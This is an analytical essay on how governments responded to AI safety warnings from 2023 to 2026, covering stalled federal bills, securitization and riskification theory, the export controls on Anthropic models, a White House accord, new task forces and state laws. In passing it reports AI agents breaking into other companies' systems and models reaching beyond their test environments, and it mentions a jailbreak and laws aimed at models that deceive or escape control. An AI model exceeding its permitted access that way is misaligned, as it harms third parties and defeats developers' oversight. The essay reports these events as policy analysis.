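Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors. Coxon and Hubinger had stressed the danger of such AI, so the new requirements are better evidence of their influence than timing alone would be. But by then Amodei had also proposed rules on self-improving AI, and Trahan's party had just won an election, so the rewrite can't be credited to Coxon alone.

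AI was still drawing attention three months after the resignation. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a new group, Irreplaceable, that had just launched a seven-figure campaign modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s to halt frontier development. More than two dozen House members had joined a new caucus on AI safety, with Moran as one of its three chairs. But there was no consensus on what a final law should include or whether it should override state laws.

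### Which condition was missing

In September 2026 the obstacle to legislation was political. Many members accepted that there was a problem, and two imperfect but bipartisan bills were available, but the people who decided what came to a vote didn't want one. Trump was openly hostile. He told the United Nations that month, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He preferred voluntary measures, such as the accord he signed with AI executives that September. On December 1, the outgoing Republican majority on the House Science Committee was still presenting AI as good news at a hearing titled "Innovation at Work".

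The election only partly solved this, because Trump can still veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everybody votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. An ordinary Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need 4 Republicans.

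These numbers make the lack of an agreed proposal more important than it was in September. While Democrats were in the minority, they could support a ban, a kill switch and an audit law at once because none of these bills was going to pass. Now they have to choose, and a stricter bill may lose the Republicans they need. Trahan's rewrite, for example, could already lose Obernolte's support.

Kingdon's model has no measure of when a proposal is ready or a political moment is favorable, so anyone explaining a failure can find a missing condition afterward. It helps to compare AI safety with restricting chip sales to China, which the same Congress found easier. On October 29, *The New York Times* reported that U.S. intelligence officials considered a former executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Within about a month, lawmakers were circulating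 provisions from four existing bills to restrict chip sales to China, and Johnson and Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

That effort had a recognized problem, drafted bills and willing leaders at the same time. None of the bills had become law by the start of December, but the effort had got further in five weeks than the response to Coxon had in twelve. Both parties already worried about China getting the chips, while Coxon was asking them to worry about what American companies would do with theirs.

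## When a risk is presented as a security threat

Members of Congress found it easier to act on Chinese access to chips than on Coxon's warning, probably in part because they already saw China as a security problem. Political scientists use the term "securitization" for when a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience then accepts measures outside normal politics. Critics who expect AI warnings to enlarge the state usually have something like this in mind, whether or not they use the word.

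### Why a speech is only an attempt

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*. An issue goes through three steps:

1. A speaker claims that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, usually a country, and that there is no time for the usual procedures.
2. An audience accepts the claim.
3. The audience tolerates measures it would otherwise reject, such as secrecy or orders that bypass the legislature.

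A speech completes only step 1, which Buzan and his co-authors called a "securitizing move". Many such moves fail. Success doesn't depend on whether the danger is real, since a government can convince people of an imaginary threat or fail to convince them of a real one.

By this standard, the warnings of 2026 mostly failed in Congress. Coxon's resignation alarmed dozens of members, but no law followed. The public went further toward step 2, since most Americans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of extinction. But accepting that a threat exists does not mean accepting exceptional measures against it, and Americans were much more united behind independent safety standards than behind stopping AI.

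The theory is vague about who the audience is. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's best models, and nobody had to persuade the voters first, only a small number of officials. If any group can count as the audience, a researcher can nearly always find one that was convinced, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

### Permanent precaution

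The political scientist Olaf Corry noticed that governments often treat climate change as very serious without suspending normal politics. In a 2012 article he called this "riskification". A threat comes from an enemy or some other outside source and a country can hope to defeat it, whereas a risk comes from conditions that make harm possible, often ones that society itself created. Governments can reduce a risk but never quite remove it, and they respond with safety margins, monitoring and routine rules. In aviation, for example, airlines file maintenance reports as a matter of routine, and inspections continue indefinitely.

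Riskification describes most AI regulation better than securitization. California's requirement that AI developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents is an ordinary law of this kind. Lingevičius (2025), in *Fortifying Digital Europe*, a doctoral dissertation at Vilnius University, interprets the EU's AI policy as riskification too. The EU sorts uses of AI into a pyramid of risk categories and relies on assessments and human oversight. It says it is protecting fundamental rights, democracy and safety, and it excludes military AI from the policy. Lingevičius thinks security still plays a part, because competition with other powers pushes the EU toward a more strategic stance.

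Securitization better fits a few American episodes, such as the sudden use of export controls against Anthropic and the secrecy around Trump's voluntary testing framework. The bills in Congress are mixed cases. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would give officials an emergency power, but the power would have legal limits and Congress would first have to pass the bill in the usual way.

People who worry about lasting state power may not find riskification the milder option. An emergency is supposed to end, but officials never have a reason to stop managing a risk that nobody can eliminate. The EU's AI Act, for example, has no expiry date. However, a company can challenge a routine rule in court and a later legislature can amend it, which is harder with a secret order. Evidence that governments handle AI through routine rules therefore answers the fear of emergency rule, but not the objection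 to permanent bureaucracy.

### Threats, risks and adversaries in 25 American texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for both patterns in the United States. They collected 25 "speech acts" (documents and public statements) from government bodies, technical and scientific groups, CNN, and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

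The table uses their counts. The percentages are simple divisions that allow for how much more often "risk" appears than the other two codes.

| Code | Times used | Together with "regulation" | Together with "militarization" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1,135 | 66 (5.8%) | 27 (2.4%) |
| Threat | 383 | 7 (1.8%) | 11 (2.9%) |
| Adversary | 255 | 1 (0.4%) | 18 (7.1%) |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells emphasize the difference between threats and risks, and regulation does come up about three times as often alongside risks as alongside threats. But militarization comes up only slightly more often with threats than with risks, and much more often with adversaries. These are small numbers, and a few long military documents could account for them, but they suggest that naming an enemy is more closely tied to militarization than using the word "threat" is.

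The framing depended heavily on who was speaking. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, referred to China 696 times in a 2019 report. Militarization made up 10.7 percent of the codes in that report and regulation 3.3 percent, compared with 1.6 percent and 20.3 percent in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Scientists mostly described humanity as the thing in danger, which researchers call macrosecuritization. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, scientists warned of existential risk and asked for "a prudent international governance regime". Two of the 25 texts treated AI as an ordinary political issue.

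Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the talk of threats to rivalry between countries and to the missions of defense bodies. They think existing regulators and their tools encourage talk of risk, because an agency that already does inspections can easily add AI to its work. The threat-based texts came mostly from Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's, but the two researchers had too few texts to tell whether the president's party mattered.

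Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider several consequences of treating AI as a security threat. It can justify bypassing normal decision-making and make treaties harder to reach. It can also help other countries by accident. If the United States made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, terrorists would find it harder to steal them too. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the world became safer. They still prefer risk management, and hope that AI will eventually become a matter of ordinary politics.

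None of this shows that a framing caused a policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose texts that discussed AI as a matter of security or risk, so the sample can't show how common such talk is. They also didn't measure whether any audience accepted it. A commission on national security will write about adversaries whether or not that persuades anyone, and an executive order will discuss regulation because it is a set of instructions to agencies. In each case, the institution's job could explain both the wording and the policy.

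The classification also involves judgment. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement as threat-based, partly because they think it goes beyond ordinary risk management. But the statement proposes no measures, and it lists AI beside pandemics, which governments usually manage as a risk.

### Mueller's objection to AGI

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Myth of AGI* that nobody is about to build a general intelligence that grows without limit. He thinks people who expect one wrongly imagine machines with desires of their own and almost unlimited power to pursue them. He warns that this belief encourages sweeping and potentially authoritarian intervention.

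If a single AI system anywhere could end humanity, a government has a reason to monitor every large computer. AI runs on the same chips, data and networks as other computing, so monitoring all AI would mean monitoring much of the digital economy.

Some proposals do look like this. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed mass surveillance as a way to stop people from developing highly destructive technologies. Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes on data centers is another example. The Sanders-Casar bill is much less drastic, but its approval requirement and prison terms are still sweeping.

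The best reply to Mueller is that people who expect superhuman AI disagree widely about the remedy. Many want outside audits and incident reports. Biden's order made developers of very large models report their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug and aircraft makers routinely face such duties, but think that a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. That seems roughly the right place to draw the line between ordinary regulation and security measures, and most of what legislators have passed is ordinary regulation.

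The case for some regulation also doesn't depend on AGI. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, and someone who agrees with Mueller about everything else could still want rules against that. Hacking is already illegal, but computer crime laws mostly punish people who break in on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do it.

Mueller argues more convincingly that reasoning from extreme stakes sets no limit on what a government should do. A legislator who accepts the danger has to find that limit elsewhere, for instance in the constitution.

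### Are catastrophic narratives hard to reverse?

Bareis and colleagues make a different criticism, that the catastrophic narrative is "creating political lock-in effects". They don't define lock-in, but the term usually means that an early choice becomes too hard to undo. They argue that politicians and the public can attend to only a few things at once, so a story in which humanity has little time left to act tends to draw attention away from other problems. Forecasts such as "a 5 percent chance", they say, make the story look more scientific than it is and give authority to the people who produce them. Regulators end up working on a speculative danger while AI used by the police, for example, gets less scrutiny.

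The American evidence is the weakest part of this argument. One of the paper's examples is SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The paper also claims that close ties among Vice President JD Vance, the investor Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped put existential risk at the center of U.S. policy. But Vance used his best-known speech on AI to warn against excessive regulation, and Andreessen ridicules the people who campaign about extinction, so they are unlikely to have locked American policy into a focus on existential risk.

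Later events also count against them. In June 2026 Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it replaced a Biden memorandum that had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Biden's version lasted about 20 months and wasn't locked in, since the next president could replace it by signing a new one.

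The computing threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order is a better example of lock-in than the one Bareis and colleagues use. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but the same number appears in California's SB 1047 and in the state law that succeeded it. Legislators copy a threshold because it already exists and companies have planned around it. This lock-in is modest, and it fixed which companies the rules cover more than how much power the state has over them.

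The complaint that warnings about extinction take up regulators' attention is harder to answer, because no one has measured how regulators divided their time before and after 2023. But the same complaint applies to any vivid story about AI, and officials in Washington have repeated a different story more faithfully than the one about extinction.

### Losing control and losing the race

People who warn that we may lose control of AI and people who warn that a rival may get it first both assume that AI will be powerful enough to decide a country's fate. The first warning is a reason to restrain developers, but the second is a reason to hurry them and have the military use their products. A speech that convinces officials of AI's power can therefore help either cause.

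American officials have mostly chosen to race for the lead in AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which combines the government's supercomputers and data to speed up science with AI. *Launching the Genesis Mission*, as published by Ballotpedia, describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance". ExecutiveGov reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program when he described the mission.

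The same reasoning shaped the response to the warnings of September 2026. On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord days earlier under which the industry would effectively police itself. Clayton described the danger in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, saying that "the risk of not being first is high". His task force, which has 120 days to report, is supposed to look for improvements under existing authorities and leave the industry mainly responsible for managing risk.

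US AI policy fits poorly with a simple version of securitization theory. An intelligence chief is running the policy, the defense secretary sits on his task force, and the talk is of adversaries, yet none of this has placed a new binding duty on the companies. NDTV Profit's *Trump Names US Intelligence Chief Clayton As AI Czar* explains that Trump thinks heavy federal rules would help China. In the opening section of his June order on frontier models, Trump also cited national security while rejecting "overly burdensome regulation."

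The race can still expand government power. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure that nobody, including a company, can disable, degrade or modify an AI system without prior approval if American forces depend on it. Under Lieu's bill, by contrast, a developer would have to keep the ability to switch its model off, and do so when ordered. Both measures would give officials a say in whether a company switches off an AI system.

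People who fear losing control of AI and people who fear a rival winning the race can disagree about how bad each outcome would be and how much slowing down would change its likelihood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down would cut the chance of losing control from 10 to 7 percent and raise the chance of a rival winning from 20 to 30 percent. Slowing down is then worthwhile if losing control would be more than 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, times as bad as a rival winning. Someone who equates losing control with extinction will think it is. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has called some existential warnings exaggerated, would presumably deny that slowing down would cut the chance of losing control by 3 points.

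An agreement that both countries could verify would remove most of the 10-point penalty, so almost anyone who worried at all about control could then support slowing down. But Trump has indicated that he does not intend to cooperate with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI. His reason is the race with China, and his decision strengthens the argument for racing.

History suggests that competition between nations usually prevails over efforts to protect humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Nathan Sears, who found that rivalry between great powers was the main reason earlier attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity had failed. Buzan and Wæver offered an explanation in 2009, arguing that people identify more strongly with a nation than with humanity, perhaps because a nation has a clear opponent. A campaigner who hopes to get safety rules by telling officials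 that AI threatens national security may get a faster military program instead.

### New names for the same agencies

Governments also frame AI through the names they give their offices. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and they removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation.

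Both institutes changed their work somewhat but kept the same powers. They continued to test models by agreement with the companies. Neither name change added or removed legal duties for developers.

Trump's renaming was much broader. On September 29, 2026, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text and describes the aim as improving the technology's public image. In the order, Trump explains that the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", an explanation that leaves out the danger.

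For now, the new term covers exactly what the old one did. The order borrows its definition of super intelligence from the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, leaves agencies' legal authority alone, and doesn't require anyone to rewrite old regulations or contracts. Officials carried it out quickly and in the same spirit:

- The topic page of the government's standards agency, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the day after the order. It still describes research, testing and guidelines.
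- State Department staff had to change emails, speeches, websites and official titles but keep legal language and historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.
- The Navy adopted the term in October, as Simkins (2026), in *A ‘super’ rebrand*, reported, and continues to cite existing statutes as written.
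- The Marine Corps told its personnel that rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use do not change with the name, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

On November 13 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's existing programs and contracts continue. Its head, Cameron Stanley, described the mission in more warlike terms, saying it was now "decisive military superiority across every domain", but the office already supported the military's Maven targeting system under its old name.

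Critics quoted in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026) called the name change marketing and objected that it exaggerates what current systems can do. It may not work very well as marketing. Climate researchers found that replacing "climate change" with stronger terms barely affected people, and Americans who oppose a local data center are mostly worried about water and electricity bills, which a new name would not change.

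The new name could confuse the debate over a ban. Campaigners use "superintelligence" to mean a future system far beyond human ability, so they can call for a ban on it without asking anybody to give up chatbots. In federal usage, "super intelligence" now includes chatbots too. The order doesn't change what Sanders and Casar would forbid, because a bill can define its own terms, but opponents can now say that they want to outlaw something Americans use every day.

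The name could eventually change somebody's duties by changing a legal definition. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and to consider whether it should replace the one for artificial intelligence. Existing laws attach duties to the older definition. If Congress replaced it, those laws could cover fewer systems or more, depending on whether the new definition was narrower or broader.

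## What governments did after the warnings, 2023 to 2026

A government's measures are a better guide than its words to how much power it has taken, because it can easily rename an agency. The table lists twelve measures that governments adopted or rejected between October 2023 and early December 2026, all aimed at the most capable AI models or the chips that run them. It leaves out pending bills, task forces, declarations between countries, and the promises that President Biden's White House collected from AI companies in 2023. The last two would only lengthen the list of voluntary measures.

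| Date | Measure | Level | Did officials cite the warnings? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden orders developers of the largest models to report to the government | 2 | They described similar dangers | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Britain opens an institute to test models by agreement | 1 | Yes, the prime minister quoted the extinction statement | Running under a new name |
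| May 2024 | The EU approves the AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models | 3 | Yes, von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement | Model duties in force since August 2025 |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | 3 | They described similar dangers | Newsom vetoed it |
| January 2025 | Biden requires licenses for AI chip exports to most of the world | 3 | No, the main reason was rivalry | Trump's Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
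| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | 2 | They described similar dangers | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | 2 | They described similar dangers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump's order on testing frontier models | 1 | No, Trump cited national security | In force, with secret terms |
| June 12, 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | 5 | No, the reason was a reported flaw | The Commerce Department lifted them on June 30 |
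| September 29, 2026 | White House accord with six companies | 1 | No, Trump calls the warnings a hoax | First deadlines on December 31 |
| October 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 | No, the subject was consumer protection | Investigation under way |
| November 19, 2026 | License rule for chips that Chinese companies use abroad | 3 | No, the reason was rivalry | In force |

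Sorted by level of state authority, they come out like this:

| Level | Listed | Still standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice and voluntary commitments | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Duties to disclose | 4 | 3 |
| 3. Mandatory tests or licenses | 4 | 2 |
| 4. Prohibitions | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Emergency command | 1 | 0 |

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, but none of these governments has banned a kind of model.

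Officials quoted the extinction statement when discussing two of the twelve measures and described similar dangers when discussing four more. All six date from 2023 to 2025. Officials gave other reasons for all five measures from 2026, the year when the warnings were loudest.

That doesn't prove the warnings had no effect in 2026, since officials can act on a warning without citing it. The count also depends on what goes into the list, and it treats a pair of subpoenas the same as a law covering 27 countries.

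The executive branch had adopted all three of the reversed measures without a new law. Biden's reporting duty lasted just under 15 months, his chip rule four months, and the controls on Anthropic 18 days. No legislature has repealed any of the laws in the table, but they are still new, and the EU has already postponed parts of its own.

### What survived Biden's order

Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, published in the Federal Register on November 1, 2023, required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, who held the finished models and how safety tests had gone. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense and collect information about it. He used only the power to collect information. Anyone who willfully refused to report risked a year in prison or a fine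 of up to $10,000, a small sum for an AI company.

The order doesn't mention extinction, but its definition of the models it covers includes those that could evade human control through deception, which AI safety researchers had long worried about. Biden had sources of alarm besides the open letters. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found plenty more to worry about.

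Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, ending the duty it placed on developers, but kept the voluntary part of Biden's approach. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that federal testing of models before release began under Biden and that the same office, since renamed, still does it by agreement with developers. By June 2026 the office had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CPO Magazine. One likely reason voluntary testing survived is that companies have little cause to lobby against a test they can decline.

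### Eighteen days in June

Trump's own AI testing order was scaled back before he signed it. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory. Trump was due to sign a milder, though still broad, version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to the law firm King & Spalding, when Trump signed the final version on June 2, the White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models because "that level of government overreach" would chill speech and innovation.

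The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days later. An Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Claude Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials about it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls the administration's internal response "frenzied". Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, with no details of the security concern, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complied the same day but objected that the flaw also affected models that had been on sale for months.

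The legal basis for the controls was shaky. Reddie explains that export controls govern goods, software and technical information that cross a border. But a customer in Paris can send Claude a question and get an answer while the model stays in the United States. Commerce treated that access as an export, and the controls ended before any court could rule on whether that was correct.

The directive's level of state authority is also hard to classify. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026) classes it as an export ban, which would be level 4. Formally, it was a licensing requirement, or level 3, because Commerce could permit individual exports and began doing so on June 26. The table lists it at level 5 because officials ordered one named company to act immediately and didn't explain their grounds to the company.

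Anthropic got its models back by making promises to the government. In the letter lifting the controls, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". A list of orders in force would not include this commitment, which outlasted the brief emergency order and covers models Anthropic hadn't built yet.

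### Is the voluntary review a license?

The controls on Anthropic changed how other companies treated requests from Washington. The administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, which the labs had previously decided themselves. In the same report, reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

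Several critics say the result amounts to a licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework that officials finalized in August as voluntary "in name only". Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a pending Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

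On paper the critics are wrong, because Trump's order plainly says that nothing in it authorizes licensing. According to the legal website Just Security, he couldn't have created a licensing system by order alone. He would have needed authority from an existing statute, which he didn't cite, or a new one from Congress, and courts would quickly have blocked a system that had neither.

But a company deciding whether to cooperate will care less about the text than about what happens if it refuses. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", according to Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. That threat has been credible since June. A developer with foreign customers or employees can lose its best product overnight, and a court ruling in its favor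 might take months. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the review seems to work much like level 3. Counting it there would give level 3 three standing measures and leave level 1 with only two.

The review criteria are secret. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, says a company's own employees face limits on using a new model during the 30-day review, and that models anyone can download are exempt. The exemption is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a model once people have copies of it. It makes more sense if officials mainly wanted to avoid burdening small developers, or doubted they could control downloads.

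The secrecy may even reduce cooperation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that companies officials haven't briefed won't volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and suggests a precedent for doing it openly. For decades, encryption export rules have publicly stated the key length that triggers controls, while the government's assessment methods have stayed classified. Officials could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

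Adam Thierer, who had warned for years that AI panic would produce heavy regulation, told Semafor that Trump's team seemed about to create something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's had. If he is right, the outcome he feared came about in a way he hadn't described. The officials responsible, who mock the people who warn of extinction, acted on a demonstration of hacking ability and a private tip about a jailbreak.

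*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order lays the groundwork for a mandatory system by setting up a government benchmark for determining when a model has become dangerous. A future Congress that wanted licensing could use that benchmark instead of inventing its own, which is useful to supporters of licensing and should worry opponents.

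### The accord of September 29

Three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord sets out four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use. This covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other computer systems unintentionally.
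2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The part of the accord about getting into other systems clearly reflects that summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine points out that three of the signatories had by then disclosed models that reached beyond their test environments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to those failures, one that formalizes self-regulation. By contrast, Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". The incidents prompted him to act when predictions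 had not, though the warnings may still have helped by making the incidents harder to dismiss as bugs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard, so each company can choose an auditor and a method that suit it. Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the meeting but didn't sign. Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

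The accord has become slightly firmer since. On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but the accord makes nobody responsible for the harder task of judging whether the auditor is any good.

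The accord's signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Legislators could use the voluntary accord to argue for a law, since the companies have already agreed to the substance, but companies could equally use it to delay one by showing that they are already doing the work. The pending bills will be the first real test of which happens.

### The task force and the subpoenas

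Jay Clayton leads the AI task force that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, along with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel chief Scott Kupor and Michael, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its 120 days began when it adopted its charter on October 15, so it has until mid-February.

In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the force's leaders warned AI companies that slow reporting and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". At their first meeting, they commissioned a report on risks to security and on the control of models, but they didn't discuss any new law or rule. Michael is building a system through which the labs would tell the government about hacks and jailbreaks early. California law already requires reports of serious incidents, so the federal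 system mostly repeats an existing duty, but no statute backs it.

Ferguson's presence matters because his agency, the Federal Trade Commission, does have legal power. In October it confirmed that it had opened an investigation that summer into possible violations of consumer protection law and had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News, it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. A company can ask a court to narrow a subpoena but can't ignore it, so the subpoenas were a firmer use of state authority than anything in the accord.

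Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission its power over deceptive practices in 1938. That power did not arise from fear of AI, and the agency needs no new law to use it. Michael Lind and Lina Khan made roughly this point when they said that existing law could deal with much of AI's danger.

The subpoenas could also give the accord some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company's broken public promises as deception. A company that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor might therefore face a case, even though no law required one. The accord's wording would make most such cases difficult, because it is hard to prove that a company failed to "aim" at something.

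The Cato Institute objects that these powers have no clear limits. Nobody has defined what counts as breaking the accord or named an agency to decide it. The Federal Trade Commission has also indicated that it may treat ideological bias in AI as a deceptive practice. An official who disliked a company's politics could then investigate its chatbot under the same law that another official uses to investigate a break-in. That doesn't show the current investigation is political, and OpenAI's agents gave the agency an obvious reason to ask questions. But the objection applies whichever party holds office, and a statute specifying what AI companies must do would address it better than the present arrangement.

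The Justice Department also has a task force, which will coordinate the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force's stated targets are mainly foreign governments, criminal gangs and fraudsters who misuse the technology. Trump's June order likewise told prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers, but neither step sets rules for how developers build models.

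### California and New York

Two American states went further than the federal government. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wrote that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, so it might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, equally risky models went unregulated.

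Newsom then asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on what to do instead. Their report the following June recommended transparency, and SB 53 largely follows it. The law drops the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement, but it requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The catastrophic risks the law covers include a model escaping its developer's control, the central fear of the extinction warnings.

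The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

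In both California and New York, legislators who took the warnings seriously proposed level 3 or higher, and governors who said they shared the concern settled for level 2. The warnings seem to have helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda, while bargaining over industry's objections determined how much power the state got. This is limited evidence for a general pattern, since it comes from only two states and New York was partly copying California.

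The penalties are small relative to revenue. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion.

The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a group to bring the lawsuits, which it has since folded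 into its larger task force. In March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered burdensome, but Congress hadn't done so by December 2026.

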